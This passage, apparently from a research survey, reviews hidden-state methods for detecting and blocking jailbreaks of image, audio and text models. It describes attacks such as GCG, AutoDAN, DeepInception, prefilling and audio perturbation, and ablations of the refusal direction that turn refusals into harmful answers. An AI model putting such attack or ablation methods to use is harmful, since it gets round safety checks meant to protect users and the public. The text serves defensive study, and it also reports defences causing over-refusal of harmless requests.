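*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) excludes even plain harmful requests from its training data. It trains a detector on benign image-text pairs and altered copies of them, using CLIP features instead of the target model's hidden states. The alterations include mismatching the image and text, adding harmful phrases to both, and inserting instruction templates. The tests include FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which also put harmful phrases into images. The training data contains no real attacks,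 but the developers knew what those attacks looked like when they designed the alterations.

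## How hidden states change while the answer is being written

The detectors described so far classify an input before the model writes its first word. A jailbroken model might also react to the harm after it has written part of the answer. This would be a delay across tokens, whereas HiddenDetect measured a delay across layers while the model processed a single token.

The multimodal evidence comes mainly from one study. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Safety Reminder* that VLMs under attack often begin to comply and only later recognise the harm, a pattern they call "delayed safety awareness".

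### Warnings near the end of the answer

Tang and colleagues found evidence for the delay in the text of answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B gave to FigStep and MM-SafetyBench attacks. They searched each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "is illegal" and "dangerous", and recorded how far into the answer each one appeared. When they allowed longer answers, the phrases clustered near the end.

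This fits the warnings that Wei and colleagues found inside jailbroken answers, and it has the same weakness. The list of phrases includes "avoid" and "It is important to note", which often have nothing to do with refusing. In one published example, LLaVA-1.5 ends its answer to a harmless question about a dog and a cat with "it is important to note" that the photo shows only one moment. Models may tend to end long answers with a caveat. Counting the same phrases in long harmless answers would show how much of the pattern this tendency explains.

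The study's hidden-state measurements come from a detector, a logistic regression on the top layer's hidden state. It runs every 16 tokens while the model writes, and flags a conversation if the probability of harm exceeds the threshold even once. On 400 harmful and 400 benign prompts, it caught 98.5% of the harmful ones with LLaVA-1.5-7B, 94.2% with MiniGPT-v2 and 96.2% with Qwen2-VL-7B. The published precision for LLaVA is 87.8%, and the two groups are the same size, so the false positive rate is

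0.985 × (1/0.878 − 1) = 0.137,

or about 14%. For the other two models it is about 14% and 10%. Tang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking causes many of the false alarms, since a 256-token answer gives the detector 16 chances to raise one.

These figures show that harmful and benign conversations differ in their hidden states. They don't show when the difference appears, because the study reports only whether the detector fired at any point, not at which token. The detector also reads a state that the researchers altered by inserting extra vectors into the text. The claim of a delay is therefore based on the wording of the answers.

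### A soft prompt inserted into the answer

The inserted vectors are part of a defence called Safety-Aware Soft Prompt Tuning (SAPT). A soft prompt, like the one in Zheng and colleagues' text-only study, consists of trained vectors instead of words. SAPT uses four vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The training imitates a jailbreak that is already under way. Tang and colleagues took a harmful request x, added the beginning of a harmful answer r and then the soft prompt s, and adjusted s to make a safe continuation y more likely. They did this by minimising

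L = −log P(y | x, r, s).

For harmless requests, they cut a good answer at a random point, inserted the soft prompt, and trained it so the model would continue the same answer. Another loss term trains the detector. The data were 227 jailbreaks from JailBreakV-28K and 1,000 harmless examples.

In use, SAPT inserts the soft prompt only when the detector gives a probability of harm above 0.9. In one FigStep example, LLaVA-1.5 starts to explain how to write credible fake news and gets as far as "can be achieved through various". SAPT then inserts the soft prompt, and the model declines and offers advice on spotting fake news instead.

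The table compares SAPT with ordinary prompt tuning, which trains a soft prompt on the same data but places it before the request. The first numeric column is the average attack success rate on FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe, and the second is the average on optimised images with three perturbation sizes. All figures except the MM-Vet scores are percentages.

| Model | Defence | Three benchmarks | Optimised images | MM-Vet score | MM-Vet questions refused |
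|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 76.1 | 94.2 | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Prompt tuning | 3.9 | 61.8 | 35.5 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SAPT | 3.2 | 3.6 | 31.0 | 1.8 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 18.2 | 91.7 | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Prompt tuning | 0.3 | 22.3 | 11.0 | 19.3 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | SAPT | 0.3 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 19.9 | 95.4 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Prompt tuning | 0.2 | 53.0 | 31.3 | 17.4 |
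| Qwen2-VL-7B | SAPT | 0.7 | 7.9 | 55.8 | 4.6 |

The position of the soft prompt makes little difference on the three benchmarks but a large difference on the optimised images. Those images push the model to open with something like "Sure, here is". A prompt placed before the request has to prevent that opening, whereas SAPT can intervene after it. The attackers in this test did not optimise their images against SAPT, so its success rates are probably a best case.

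SAPT slows generation by about 10%. Checking more often than every 16 tokens stops more attacks but lowers the MM-Vet score. The harmless training examples are necessary. Without them, attack success rates on LLaVA fell to 1% or less, but its MM-Vet score dropped to 28.7. Tang and colleagues did not test text attacks such as GCG, and they acknowledge that a good threshold may be hard to find in practice.

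The results show that a VLM can still refuse after it has begun to comply, but not that it had detected the harm by itself. The soft prompt was trained to trigger a refusal after harmful text, and that text is already in the context when SAPT inserts the prompt.

### Refusal signals in text-only models

The finer measurements, token by token, come from text-only models. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, followed individual attention heads through the answer. An attention head is one of the parallel units that move information between tokens within a layer. They scored each head by how strongly its output a favours "Sorry" over "Sure",

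refusal score = a · (u_Sorry − u_Sure),

where the u's are the columns of the unembedding matrix for these two words. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to "Sorry" on harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to "Sure" on harmless ones. He and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish harmful from safe prompts, and applied a probe to each token of the answer.

Successful jailbreaks showed two patterns. With a DeepInception prompt, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, the refusal signal was absent from the start and the model answered directly. With an AutoDAN prompt, the refusal signal was strong at first and the model began "Sorry, I cannot", but the signal then faded and the model gave harmful instructions. This second pattern reverses the order reported for VLMs, where compliance comes first and the warning later.

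Each token-by-token plot covers a single prompt, so the plots don't show how common each pattern is. The fading is also hard to interpret. The head in layer 21 promotes the word "Sorry", which normally comes at the beginning of a refusal. Even on a plain harmful request that the model refused, the signal was strong mainly in the first part of the answer. A weaker signal later on may just mean that the model has finished apologizing.

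A jailbreak can also succeed without suppressing this head. In Llama-2-7B, DeepInception reduced the head's activity to 10% of its level on plain harmful requests, but GCG left it at 100%. GCG instead raised the activity of the "Sure" head from about 0 to 0.98, on a scale where harmless requests score 1.

### Token scores over time

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured something similar from the model's output alone. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, uses the scores that the model gives to every possible next token. At each step t it computes a margin,

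S_t = (mean score of compliance words) − (mean score of refusal words),

from the ten highest-scoring tokens on each of two lists. The compliance list includes "Sure" and "Step 1", and the refusal list includes "Sorry" and "illegal". If the means are 6.0 and 4.5, the margin is 1.5 and the scores lean towards compliance. A negative margin means that they lean towards refusal.

The researchers tested three attacks on four text-only models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B), with 60 harmful requests for each combination. Successful and failed attacks separated within the first five tokens. The average margin over those tokens predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.771. That figure pools all the combinations, so it partly reflects differences between models and attacks. The average AUROC within a combination was 0.717, and searching for refusal keywords gave 0.702.

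In 40% of failed attacks, the margin started out leaning towards compliance but its average over the answer was negative, meaning it leaned towards refusal. The same was true of only 7.7% of successful attacks, so a shift towards refusal during the answer is mostly a sign that the attack is failing. However, the shift can come too late to stop the attack. On one question put to Mistral, the margin first turned negative at token 5 in a failed attack and at token 42 in a successful one.

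Park and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule that replaces the answer with a refusal if the margin has not become negative within five tokens. The rule reduced the average attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but it had no effect on an attack spread over several messages in any of the four models.

It also raised no false alarms on ordinary harmless questions, which is odd. Taken literally, the rule flags any question whose margin doesn't turn negative within five tokens, which would mean the margin turned negative on all of these questions even though the model was answering normally. So a negative margin can't always indicate refusal. Harmless questions in the GCG attack format also had negative average margins in three of the four models.

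The rule wrongly stopped 46% of the answers to harmless questions written in the format of the attacks. A variant that also uses the margin measured before the answer begins reduced this to 12.6%. Much of what the rule detects is evidently the attack's format.

### Drift towards the harmful region

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) monitored the hidden states of text-only models while the models wrote their answers. They first defined a benign and a malicious region of the hidden-state space, using 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. To do this, they reduced the hidden states to 64 dimensions with PCA and fitted a mean and covariance to each group. They used instructions rather than answers because models refuse many malicious instructions, which leaves few harmful answers to learn from.

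Two quantities describe where a new state lies. Like Hua and colleagues' MCD score, the risk score at token t is a difference between two Mahalanobis distances,

P_t = D_benign − D_malicious,

and rises as the state moves towards the malicious region. The safety margin is the distance left before an alarm threshold γ,

M_t = γ − P_t,

and falls as the risk score rises. Suppose γ is 3. A state at distance 5 from the benign region and 4 from the malicious one has a risk score of 1 and a safety margin of 2. If it moves to distances 8 and 4, the risk score rises to 4 and the margin drops to −1.

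The hidden states at the end of a jailbreak prompt often overlapped with those of benign prompts, but they drifted towards the malicious region as the model wrote its answer. In Llama-2-7B, the safety margin stayed high for more than 37 tokens before it collapsed, while in Vicuna-7B it dropped almost at once. Liu and colleagues describe this as unmasking, because a purpose that can be disguised in the prompt becomes clear once the model writes concrete instructions.

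The detector built on this, TrajGuard, smooths the risk score because single tokens are noisy. At each of eight selected layers, it takes a trimmed average over a sliding window of eight tokens. It averages the layers to get a value r_t, and then updates a running score,

p_t = 0.2 r_t + 0.8 p_{t−1}, with p₀ = 0.

If the running score stays at or above the threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and uses a separate prompt to have the same language model judge whether the request and the partial answer are safe. If the verdict is "unsafe", TrajGuard ends the answer. If it is "safe", TrajGuard resets the running score to zero and the model continues.

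The smoothing also adds a delay. Suppose r_t is 10 at every token and the threshold is 5. The running score goes 2.0, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9, 6.7, 7.4, and the judge is called at the sixth token, even though the hidden state has not drifted. TrajGuard typically stopped attacks after 18 to 33 tokens, and DeepInception attacks after about 86. The alarm went off at those points, which are later than the change in the hidden states.

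Liu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on four models and report an average defence rate of 95%, false positives under 1.5%, and a cost of 5.2 milliseconds per token. All three figures need some context:

- Many of the attacks would have failed anyway. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was about 65%, and TrajGuard reduced it to about 5%. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model that read only the prompts, reduced it to about 8%.
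- The false positive figure is an increase over what the model already does. Vicuna-7B's rate on the harmless questions in XSTest rose from 37.0% to 38.5%. On ordinary instructions there was no increase.
- The time cost compares well with the 38.5 milliseconds per token for Llama Guard 3. It is low because TrajGuard rarely calls the judge on ordinary instructions, about 6 times per 100. On XSTest it calls the judge about 47 times per 100 questions.

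Without the judge, the false positive rate on the benign test questions rose by 18.4 points instead of 1.0. In another variant, the judge checked the answer every 40 tokens and nothing monitored the hidden states. False positives again rose by 1.0 point, but the added time per answer rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds. There is no attack success rate for that variant, so it is unclear whether reading the hidden states makes the model any safer than reading the text, or only makes the checks faster.

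The defence performed worst on Mistral-7B, where 19% of DeepInception attacks and 19% of cipher attacks still succeeded. In a cipher attack, the user and the model communicate in code. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker with access to the model and the defence could try to keep the hidden states out of the malicious region.

### Signals left in the prompt

Even if hidden states drift during the answer, the model may have had some sign of the harm when it started. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think so in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, again from text-only models. They looked for refusal activity at earlier positions in the prompt rather than at the last token.

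One method takes a hidden state from a harmful prompt, such as "How to make a bomb?", puts it in the same place in a harmless prompt that differs by one word, such as "How to make a cake?", and checks whether the model now refuses. Copying states at the words before "bomb" changes nothing, because those states are identical in both prompts. Across 40 pairs, the effect peaked just after the harmful word, in the middle layers. It weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying three layers' states at the token after the harmful word caused refusals in over 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% for the last token.

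An attack like GCG adds a string of characters after the request. Each token's hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the string can change the last token's state but not the states of the request's tokens. Those states still contain any refusal activity the harmful words caused.

Hu and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator). A small convolutional network scans the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at about ten middle layers, covering three neighbouring layers and two to five neighbouring tokens at a time. It keeps only the strongest response from anywhere in the prompt. They trained SALO on about 5,500 ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, with the known jailbreaks removed.

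The table compares SALO with a difference-in-means direction applied only to the last token at the same layers. It shows the percentage of inputs each method caught when the thresholds were set to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

| Model | Detector | Plain harmful requests | GCG | Prefilling | AutoDAN |
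|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last-token direction | 13.3 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SALO | 98.3 | 85.4 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Last-token direction | 50.4 | 0 | 42.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SALO | 99.0 | 88.3 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

The last-token direction missed almost every GCG attack, while SALO caught most of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the attacks seem to suppress the signal along this direction, since it caught half of the plain harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, it caught only 13% of the plain requests, so it was a poor detector even without an attack. A trained linear probe caught 64% of the GCG attacks on Llama and 83% on Qwen.

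The position argument doesn't apply to AutoDAN, which surrounds the request with a story and so can alter how the model processes it. SALO still detected nearly all of these attacks. When the researchers averaged the network's responses instead of keeping the strongest one, detection of AutoDAN on Llama fell from 100% to zero, which suggests that the useful signal is at a few tokens in a long prompt.

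In a further test on Qwen2.5-7B, an attacker optimised the GCG string against both SALO and the model. SALO's detection rate on 70 prompts fell from 98.6% to 84.3%. Most of the attacks that got past it no longer made sense, and the rate of harmful answers fell from 25.7% to 7%. The attack ran for only 50 steps, so a longer one might do better. Requests in an encoding the model doesn't understand may also escape detection, because SALO works only if the model registers the harm.

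The prompt's hidden states may still encode that the request is harmful, rather than a decision to refuse it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adding a harmfulness direction also made models refuse, so a copied state that causes refusals could carry either signal, or just the information that the request is about a bomb. In any of these cases, information about the harm is present before the answer begins, so a warning that appears late in the answer may express information the model already had.

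### Late recognition or harmful words

A simpler explanation for drift during the answer is that it may reflect the model's output rather than a late recognition of the user's intent. Once the model has written three steps for making a weapon, its hidden state encodes those steps as well as the request. Malicious instructions contain the same kind of words, so the state will probably move towards the region where they lie.

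TrajGuard's comparison does not rule this out, because its baseline curve comes from benign answers, which differ from the jailbroken ones in both the purpose of the request and the words of the answer. Park and colleagues used harmless requests in the attack format, which controls for the format, but the answers still contain no harmful words.

Some of their data favours the simpler explanation. They also projected the hidden states of a middle layer onto a direction from harmless to harmful prompts, and compared how this projection and the token scores changed over time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token scores usually changed one step before the projection did. The researchers attribute this to feedback, in which each word the model writes changes the next hidden state. The correlation was much weaker in Mistral and Gemma, and in Qwen it had the wrong sign for two of the three attacks.

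One precaution is to read the hidden state at the start of the answer, before later words can affect it. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) do this in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, a study of VLMs that decline to answer harmless visual questions. Reading the state this early removes most of the feedback, but it can't detect recognition that occurs later in the answer.

A better control would vary the request and the answer separately. The researcher would write the answers in advance and feed them to the model word by word, so that the same text follows both a jailbreak and a harmless request of similar form. Suppose the average risk scores after 50 tokens were as follows:

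| | Harmless answer text | Harmful answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0 | 6 |
| Jailbreak request | 1 | 7 |

Here the harmful words add 6 points whichever request comes before them, and the request adds only 1, so the drift would be almost entirely due to the output. If the model detected the intent late and independently of its own words, the score in the lower left cell should rise as the answer gets longer, even though the text is harmless. If the harmful words changed how the model represented the request, they would have a larger effect after a jailbreak than after a harmless request, and the lower right cell should be well above 7.

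Answers that don't fit the request could themselves produce unusual hidden states, so the harmless requests should be ones where harmful text is a plausible answer, such as translating a threatening letter for the police. It would also help to run the same texts through a base model without safety training. If the base model's hidden states drifted just as far, the drift would not depend on refusal training.

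## Audio, video and image-grounding tasks

Most multimodal results so far come from models that take a still image and write a chat answer. Similar experiments now cover models that take speech or video as input, and VLMs that answer by marking a place in the image.

### Risk and refusal signals in audio models

An audio-language model has the same parts as a VLM, but with an audio encoder instead of an image encoder. Attackers can disguise a harmful request by speaking it in another language, spread it over a dialogue between several speakers, or add optimised noise to the recording. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such jailbreaks succeed because the model misses the harm or because it recognises the harm but fails to refuse, as Wei and colleagues proposed for images. They tested Qwen2-Audio-7B, VITA-1.5, Ultravox v0.5, Phi-4-Multimodal, Voxtral-Small-24B and Gemma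 4 E4B.

They took two measurements at every layer. For the first, they collected harmful inputs that had led to unsafe answers and benign inputs that had led to safe ones, and trained a linear probe on the last-token states. The probe's AUROC on held-out inputs indicates how much information about risk the layer contains. The second measurement uses the logit lens while the model writes its answer. At each of the T steps, it adds up the probabilities p of all tokens that typically open a refusal, and then averages over the steps:

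R_ℓ = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_w p_{ℓ,t}(w), for w in the refusal openings.

In Qwen2-Audio, the probe's AUROC rises in the middle and late layers, while R stays near zero even in the last ones. Liao and colleagues call this the risk-to-refusal gap and report a similar pattern in the other five models. (The paper shows the AUROC as a curve and prints no values.)

The refusal score is low partly because the inputs included only harmful requests that the model had answered, so refusal openings had to be unlikely in the last layers. Averaging over the answer also hides refusals. If "Sorry" has a probability of 1 at the first of 100 tokens and refusal openings have a probability of 0 after that, R is only 0.01. A curve for harmful requests that the model refused would show a normal value for comparison.

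The probe has the same problem as Wei and colleagues' probes, because attacks and benign inputs may differ in ways other than harmfulness. Liao and colleagues used plain synthetic speech for the benign recordings when training their defence. If the probes used similar recordings, they could have learned to recognise distorted audio or a conversation between several people. The recognition account predicts the gap, but the gap doesn't show that the model judged the requests harmful.

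### The AEGIS defence and its costs

The defence, also called AEGIS, reads the last-token state at one middle layer. A small network f turns it into a risk score g = σ(f(h)) between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, AEGIS changes the hidden states in later layers:

h ← h + α g B A h.

A compresses the hidden state h to a few numbers, and B expands them again. Training adjusts only A, B and the risk network. If B A h is (0.5, −1) and α is 2, a request with a risk score of 0.9 gets a correction of (0.9, −1.8). AEGIS then increases α until the model meets a refusal criterion.

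Across the six models and three collections of audio attacks, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. It fell to 2.6% when the training data left out the collection used in the test. Voxtral did worst in this second test, where its share of unsafe answers fell from 18.9% to 10.3% on one collection and from 22.8% to 13.2% on another.

The main drawback is that the models refuse more harmless requests. On a spoken version of XSTest, the refusal rate rose by 6.3 percentage points on average, from about 17% to 23%. It nearly doubled in Gemma 4 (10.8% to 21.2%) and more than tripled in Voxtral (3.2% to 10.9%), although Liao and colleagues call the overall increase marginal. Audio models already refuse too much in some tests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that Gemini-2.5 refused 66.2% of harmless recordings that seem harmful.

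The table compares defences on Qwen2-Audio. The first three columns show unsafe rates in per cent, and the last shows the percentage-point change in refusals of harmless XSTest requests. The AEGIS rows show results on the harder test.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Transcribe the audio first | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
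| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 |
| AEGIS without the risk score | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +21.9 |
| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

Without the risk score, AEGIS corrects every input and stops about as many attacks as it does with the score. The correction can evidently produce refusals by itself, so its success does not show that the original model had detected the harm. The risk score mainly keeps AEGIS from correcting harmless requests. Liao and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade AEGIS.

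### Where refusal of spoken requests depends on the hidden state

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) removed directions from the hidden states, as Arditi and colleagues did in text-only models, to find out whether refusal of spoken requests depends on the audio parts of the model or on the language model behind them.

They had a synthetic voice read out 588 harmful prompts and 588 benign prompts on the same topics, such as how to contain malware instead of how to write it. At each site in the model, they computed the difference in means between the two groups. They then removed this direction at one site at a time and measured the change in a refusal margin,

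G = log(P_refuse / P_comply),

where P_refuse is the total probability that the answer begins with a refusal opening such as "Sorry", and P_comply is the same for openings such as "Sure". For harmful requests to Qwen2.5-Omni, G averaged 6.85, so a refusal opening was about 940 times as likely as a compliant one. Removing the direction at layer 16 changed G by −7.10, to −0.25, which makes the compliant openings slightly more likely. These results come from four categories of harm that Foo and Lee had left out when computing the direction.

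Removing the direction at the connector, which passes the audio vectors to the language model, changed G by only −0.013, and removing 16 directions there changed it by −0.14. The model uses the audio, since setting the encoder's whole output to zero changed G by −4.7. But refusal depends most on a direction in the middle and later layers of the language model, with the largest effect (−9.19) at layer 17. The other four audio models also showed much larger effects in the language model than at the connector.

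Every language-model layer tested separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.997. This includes layer 8, where removing the direction changed G by only −0.10. A high AUROC at a layer, like the one behind the risk-to-refusal gap, is therefore little evidence of whether refusal depends on that layer. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together changed G by −6.01. Later layers may compensate when only one layer loses the signal, but layer 15 alone has a large effect, so this test cannot show whether they do.

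Much of the effect comes from the wording of the prompts, since only the benign ones were written from templates. With naturally worded benign prompts from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, though it was still far larger than at layer 8 (−0.03). Foo and Lee therefore describe the direction as linked to refusal rather than as a pure measure of harm.

A change in G also doesn't always change the answer. The table shows the average margin before the intervention, how much the margin changed, and the share of refusals that became harmful answers.

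| Model | Margin before | Change | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox v0.4.1 | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

In the first two models, the change is larger than the original margin, so the average margin becomes negative. In the other two, it stays positive, which may be why they mostly kept refusing. The comparison is rough because the margins and changes come from separate runs.

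### Do text and speech share a refusal direction?

At least in Qwen2.5-Omni, a hidden-state direction computed from text largely works on speech too. Foo and Lee computed a direction from written versions of the prompts and removed it while the model processed speech. This had 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. When they instead removed the speech direction while the model processed text, it had 73% of the effect of the text direction. The two directions are close but not identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.76. The recordings are word-for-word readings of the prompts, and the model may convert them to something like a transcript internally. Human speech, or attacks that rely on tone or background sounds, could give different results.

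Lin, Li and colleagues' results in *SARSteer* (2025) seem to contradict this. They computed two vectors from spoken questions, and adding either one to the hidden states made Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio less safe. The text-only results predict this for the first vector, which is the mean of the harmless states minus the mean of the harmful ones. It points the opposite way to Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, so it should weaken refusal. The second vector points from answered harmful speech to refused harmful speech, so its failure is evidence against a usable direction in speech, although it was estimated from only 100 harmful recordings split into two groups. A vector computed from written refusals did work on speech, which agrees with Foo and Lee's result. This is the method listed as SARSteer in the table of defences, and it greatly increased refusals of harmless requests.

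*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) also reports a refusal direction shared across input types. Its defence raised refusals of harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2%, but in Liao and colleagues' comparison it barely changed the unsafe rates of Qwen2-Audio.

### Text directions for images and video

If text and other inputs share a refusal direction, developers could improve multimodal safety without collecting harmful images or videos. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested this on five VLMs. They computed a refusal direction from written instructions only and increased each image input's component along it. The models refused more unsafe images, but also more safe ones. When the change was applied at one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused to caption 96.4% of the safe images.

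The reason is that safe and unsafe images both lie towards the refusal end of the text direction, even though the unmodified model refuses almost none of the safe ones. The method D'Incà and colleagues propose, MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), therefore re-centres the hidden states first. It subtracts the mean state for 128 randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content:

h_c = h − μ_neutral.

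MARS then steers an input only if h_c has a positive component along the refusal direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0), a safe photo lies at (5, 1), an unsafe one at (7, 2), and the coloured images average (6, 1). Before re-centring, the photos' components are 5 and 7, so MARS would steer both towards refusal. After re-centring, they are −1 and 1, so it would steer only the unsafe photo.

Re-centring doesn't make the direction better at detecting unsafe images, because it subtracts the same amount from every image's component along the direction and so leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. D'Incà and colleagues show that the separation between safe and unsafe images increases, but they measure it with cosine similarity, which divides each component by the length of the hidden state, and re-centring changes that length. Re-centring does provide a sensible zero point, which a detector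 might need if it uses a single threshold for text and images, but not if its threshold is set on images.

The size of the push is the distance from h_c to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text instructions and one for accepted ones. MARS uses the component along the refusal direction only to determine whether to steer, so an image barely on the refusal side can get as large a push as a clearly unsafe one. This may explain some of the remaining refusals of safe images. MARS chooses its layer using text and the coloured images, and during the answer it steers only the first token.

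The table gives refusal rates in per cent. The models had to write captions for the images. The videos show harmful content and come with neutral questions.

| Model | Unsafe images, no defence | Unsafe images, MARS | Safe images, MARS | Safe images, MARS without re-centring | Harmful videos, no defence | Harmful videos, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 | not tested | not tested |
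| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 | 28.8 | 69.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 63.9 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 14.8 | 28.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 26.2 | 78.2 |

The text direction clearly carries over to video in three of the four models tested, but InternVL3.5 still answered most of the harmful videos. Refusing to caption an unsafe image is not always right, since a content moderator may need the description. General ability stayed about the same in four models, but Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

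D'Incà and colleagues list three limitations of MARS. The language model must already have a refusal direction, subtracting one average may not fully correct for the type of input, and the model still refuses some safe inputs. The first requirement may not be very strict. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33% of the harmful instructions used to compute its direction, but MARS raised its refusals by 32 percentage points on HADES and 28 on the unsafe images.

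*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) finds that the more an image or other non-text input shifted the hidden states, the less the text refusal direction separated harmful from harmless inputs, and the more often attacks succeeded. A single constant shift would not cause this loss of separation. Counteracting the shift restored the separation and made the models safer.

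### Requests to locate something in an image

Some VLMs can answer by marking an object with a point or a box, a task called visual grounding. A robot or computer-use agent may act on those coordinates directly. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs 15,401 harmful questions about images, in one form that requested text and another that requested a location. One question was which object to put on a conveyor belt to injure a person nearby.

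Models refused far less often when they had to give a location than when they answered in text. The average refusal rate fell from 62.9% for text to 19.4% for locations on directly harmful requests, from 75.9% to 16.7% on questions that invite stereotypes about people in a picture, and from 43.8% to 12.7% on robot safety. A difference remained even when a system prompt let models refuse by returning dummy coordinates.

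Shayegani and colleagues then compared last-token states in two of the models with a refusal direction computed from text. They placed each state h on a scale,

position = (h − c₀) · (c₁ − c₀) / ‖c₁ − c₀‖²,

where c₀ is the mean state of harmless written prompts and c₁ that of harmful ones, so these means lie at 0 and 1. The table gives average positions for location requests in the middle and upper layers, before and after safety training.

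| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Benign, before | Benign, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReasoner-7B | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Before the training, harmful requests in VisionReasoner lay near the harmless end of the scale, only 0.04 above benign ones, so a detector using this direction would probably have missed many of them. The absolute positions are hard to interpret because the scale comes from text and has no correction like the one in MARS. After the training, VisionReasoner refused 85% to 97% of harmful location requests, depending on the type of harm, although their average position was only 0.49. A threshold halfway along the scale would therefore miss many requests that the model refuses.

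A model may still recognise harm when its hidden state lies near the harmless end. VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a location. On the stereotype questions, this reasoning favoured refusal 64.5% of the time, but the model still marked someone in over 99% of cases. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can recognise a problem and fail to refuse. This pattern was much rarer for directly harmful requests (about 12%) and robot safety (3%). The reasoning comes after the last prompt token, so the recognition may not yet be present in the state that a detector reads.

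The safety training used only 120 to 300 refusals per model, along with harmless requests and ordinary location tasks. When Qwen3-VL's safety examples covered only text answers, it refused at most 3% of harmful location requests, fewer than before training. When they covered only location requests, it refused more harmful requests of both kinds, but it also refused 55% of the harmless requests in a separate test, up from 15%.

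Text-only models that plan a robot's actions show a related difference. An instruction can sound harmless but be dangerous once a robot carries it out. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these physical jailbreaks and ordinary text jailbreaks produce separable signals in the hidden states, so a detector for one may not catch the other. The paper's probe for physical risk was right 86 to 88% of the time and flagged 12 to 14% of safe tasks, compared with 25 to 39% for language models of the same size acting as judges.

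## A controlled comparison of directions across model families

CMRM, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem each subtract a vector from the hidden state, but they use different vectors, layers, strengths and models, so their original results can't show how much the choice of vector matters. In July 2026, Yin and colleagues compared several vectors under the same conditions, keeping the size of the change to the hidden state equal.

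The comparison covered five models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B), each at an early, a middle and a late layer, giving 15 model-layer combinations. The harmful prompts came from FigStep, HADES, JailBreakV-28K and MM-SafetyBench. Each prompt had a text-only version, one with a benign image and one with a jailbreak image.

Let Δh_B be the shift that the benign image causes in one prompt's hidden state. Each intervention at a layer is then

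ĥ = h − ‖Δh_B‖ v,

where v is a vector of length 1. If the benign image moves a state by 20 units, every intervention moves that state by 20 units, and only the direction differs. The researchers tried four directions:

- the shared image direction, which is the direction of the average benign-image shift;
- a text refusal direction, from the difference between refused and answered text-only prompts;
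- an attack-specific direction, the average jailbreak-image shift minus the average benign-image shift;
- a random direction, drawn anew for each prompt.

The fifth intervention leaves the hidden states alone and adds an instruction to ignore the image.

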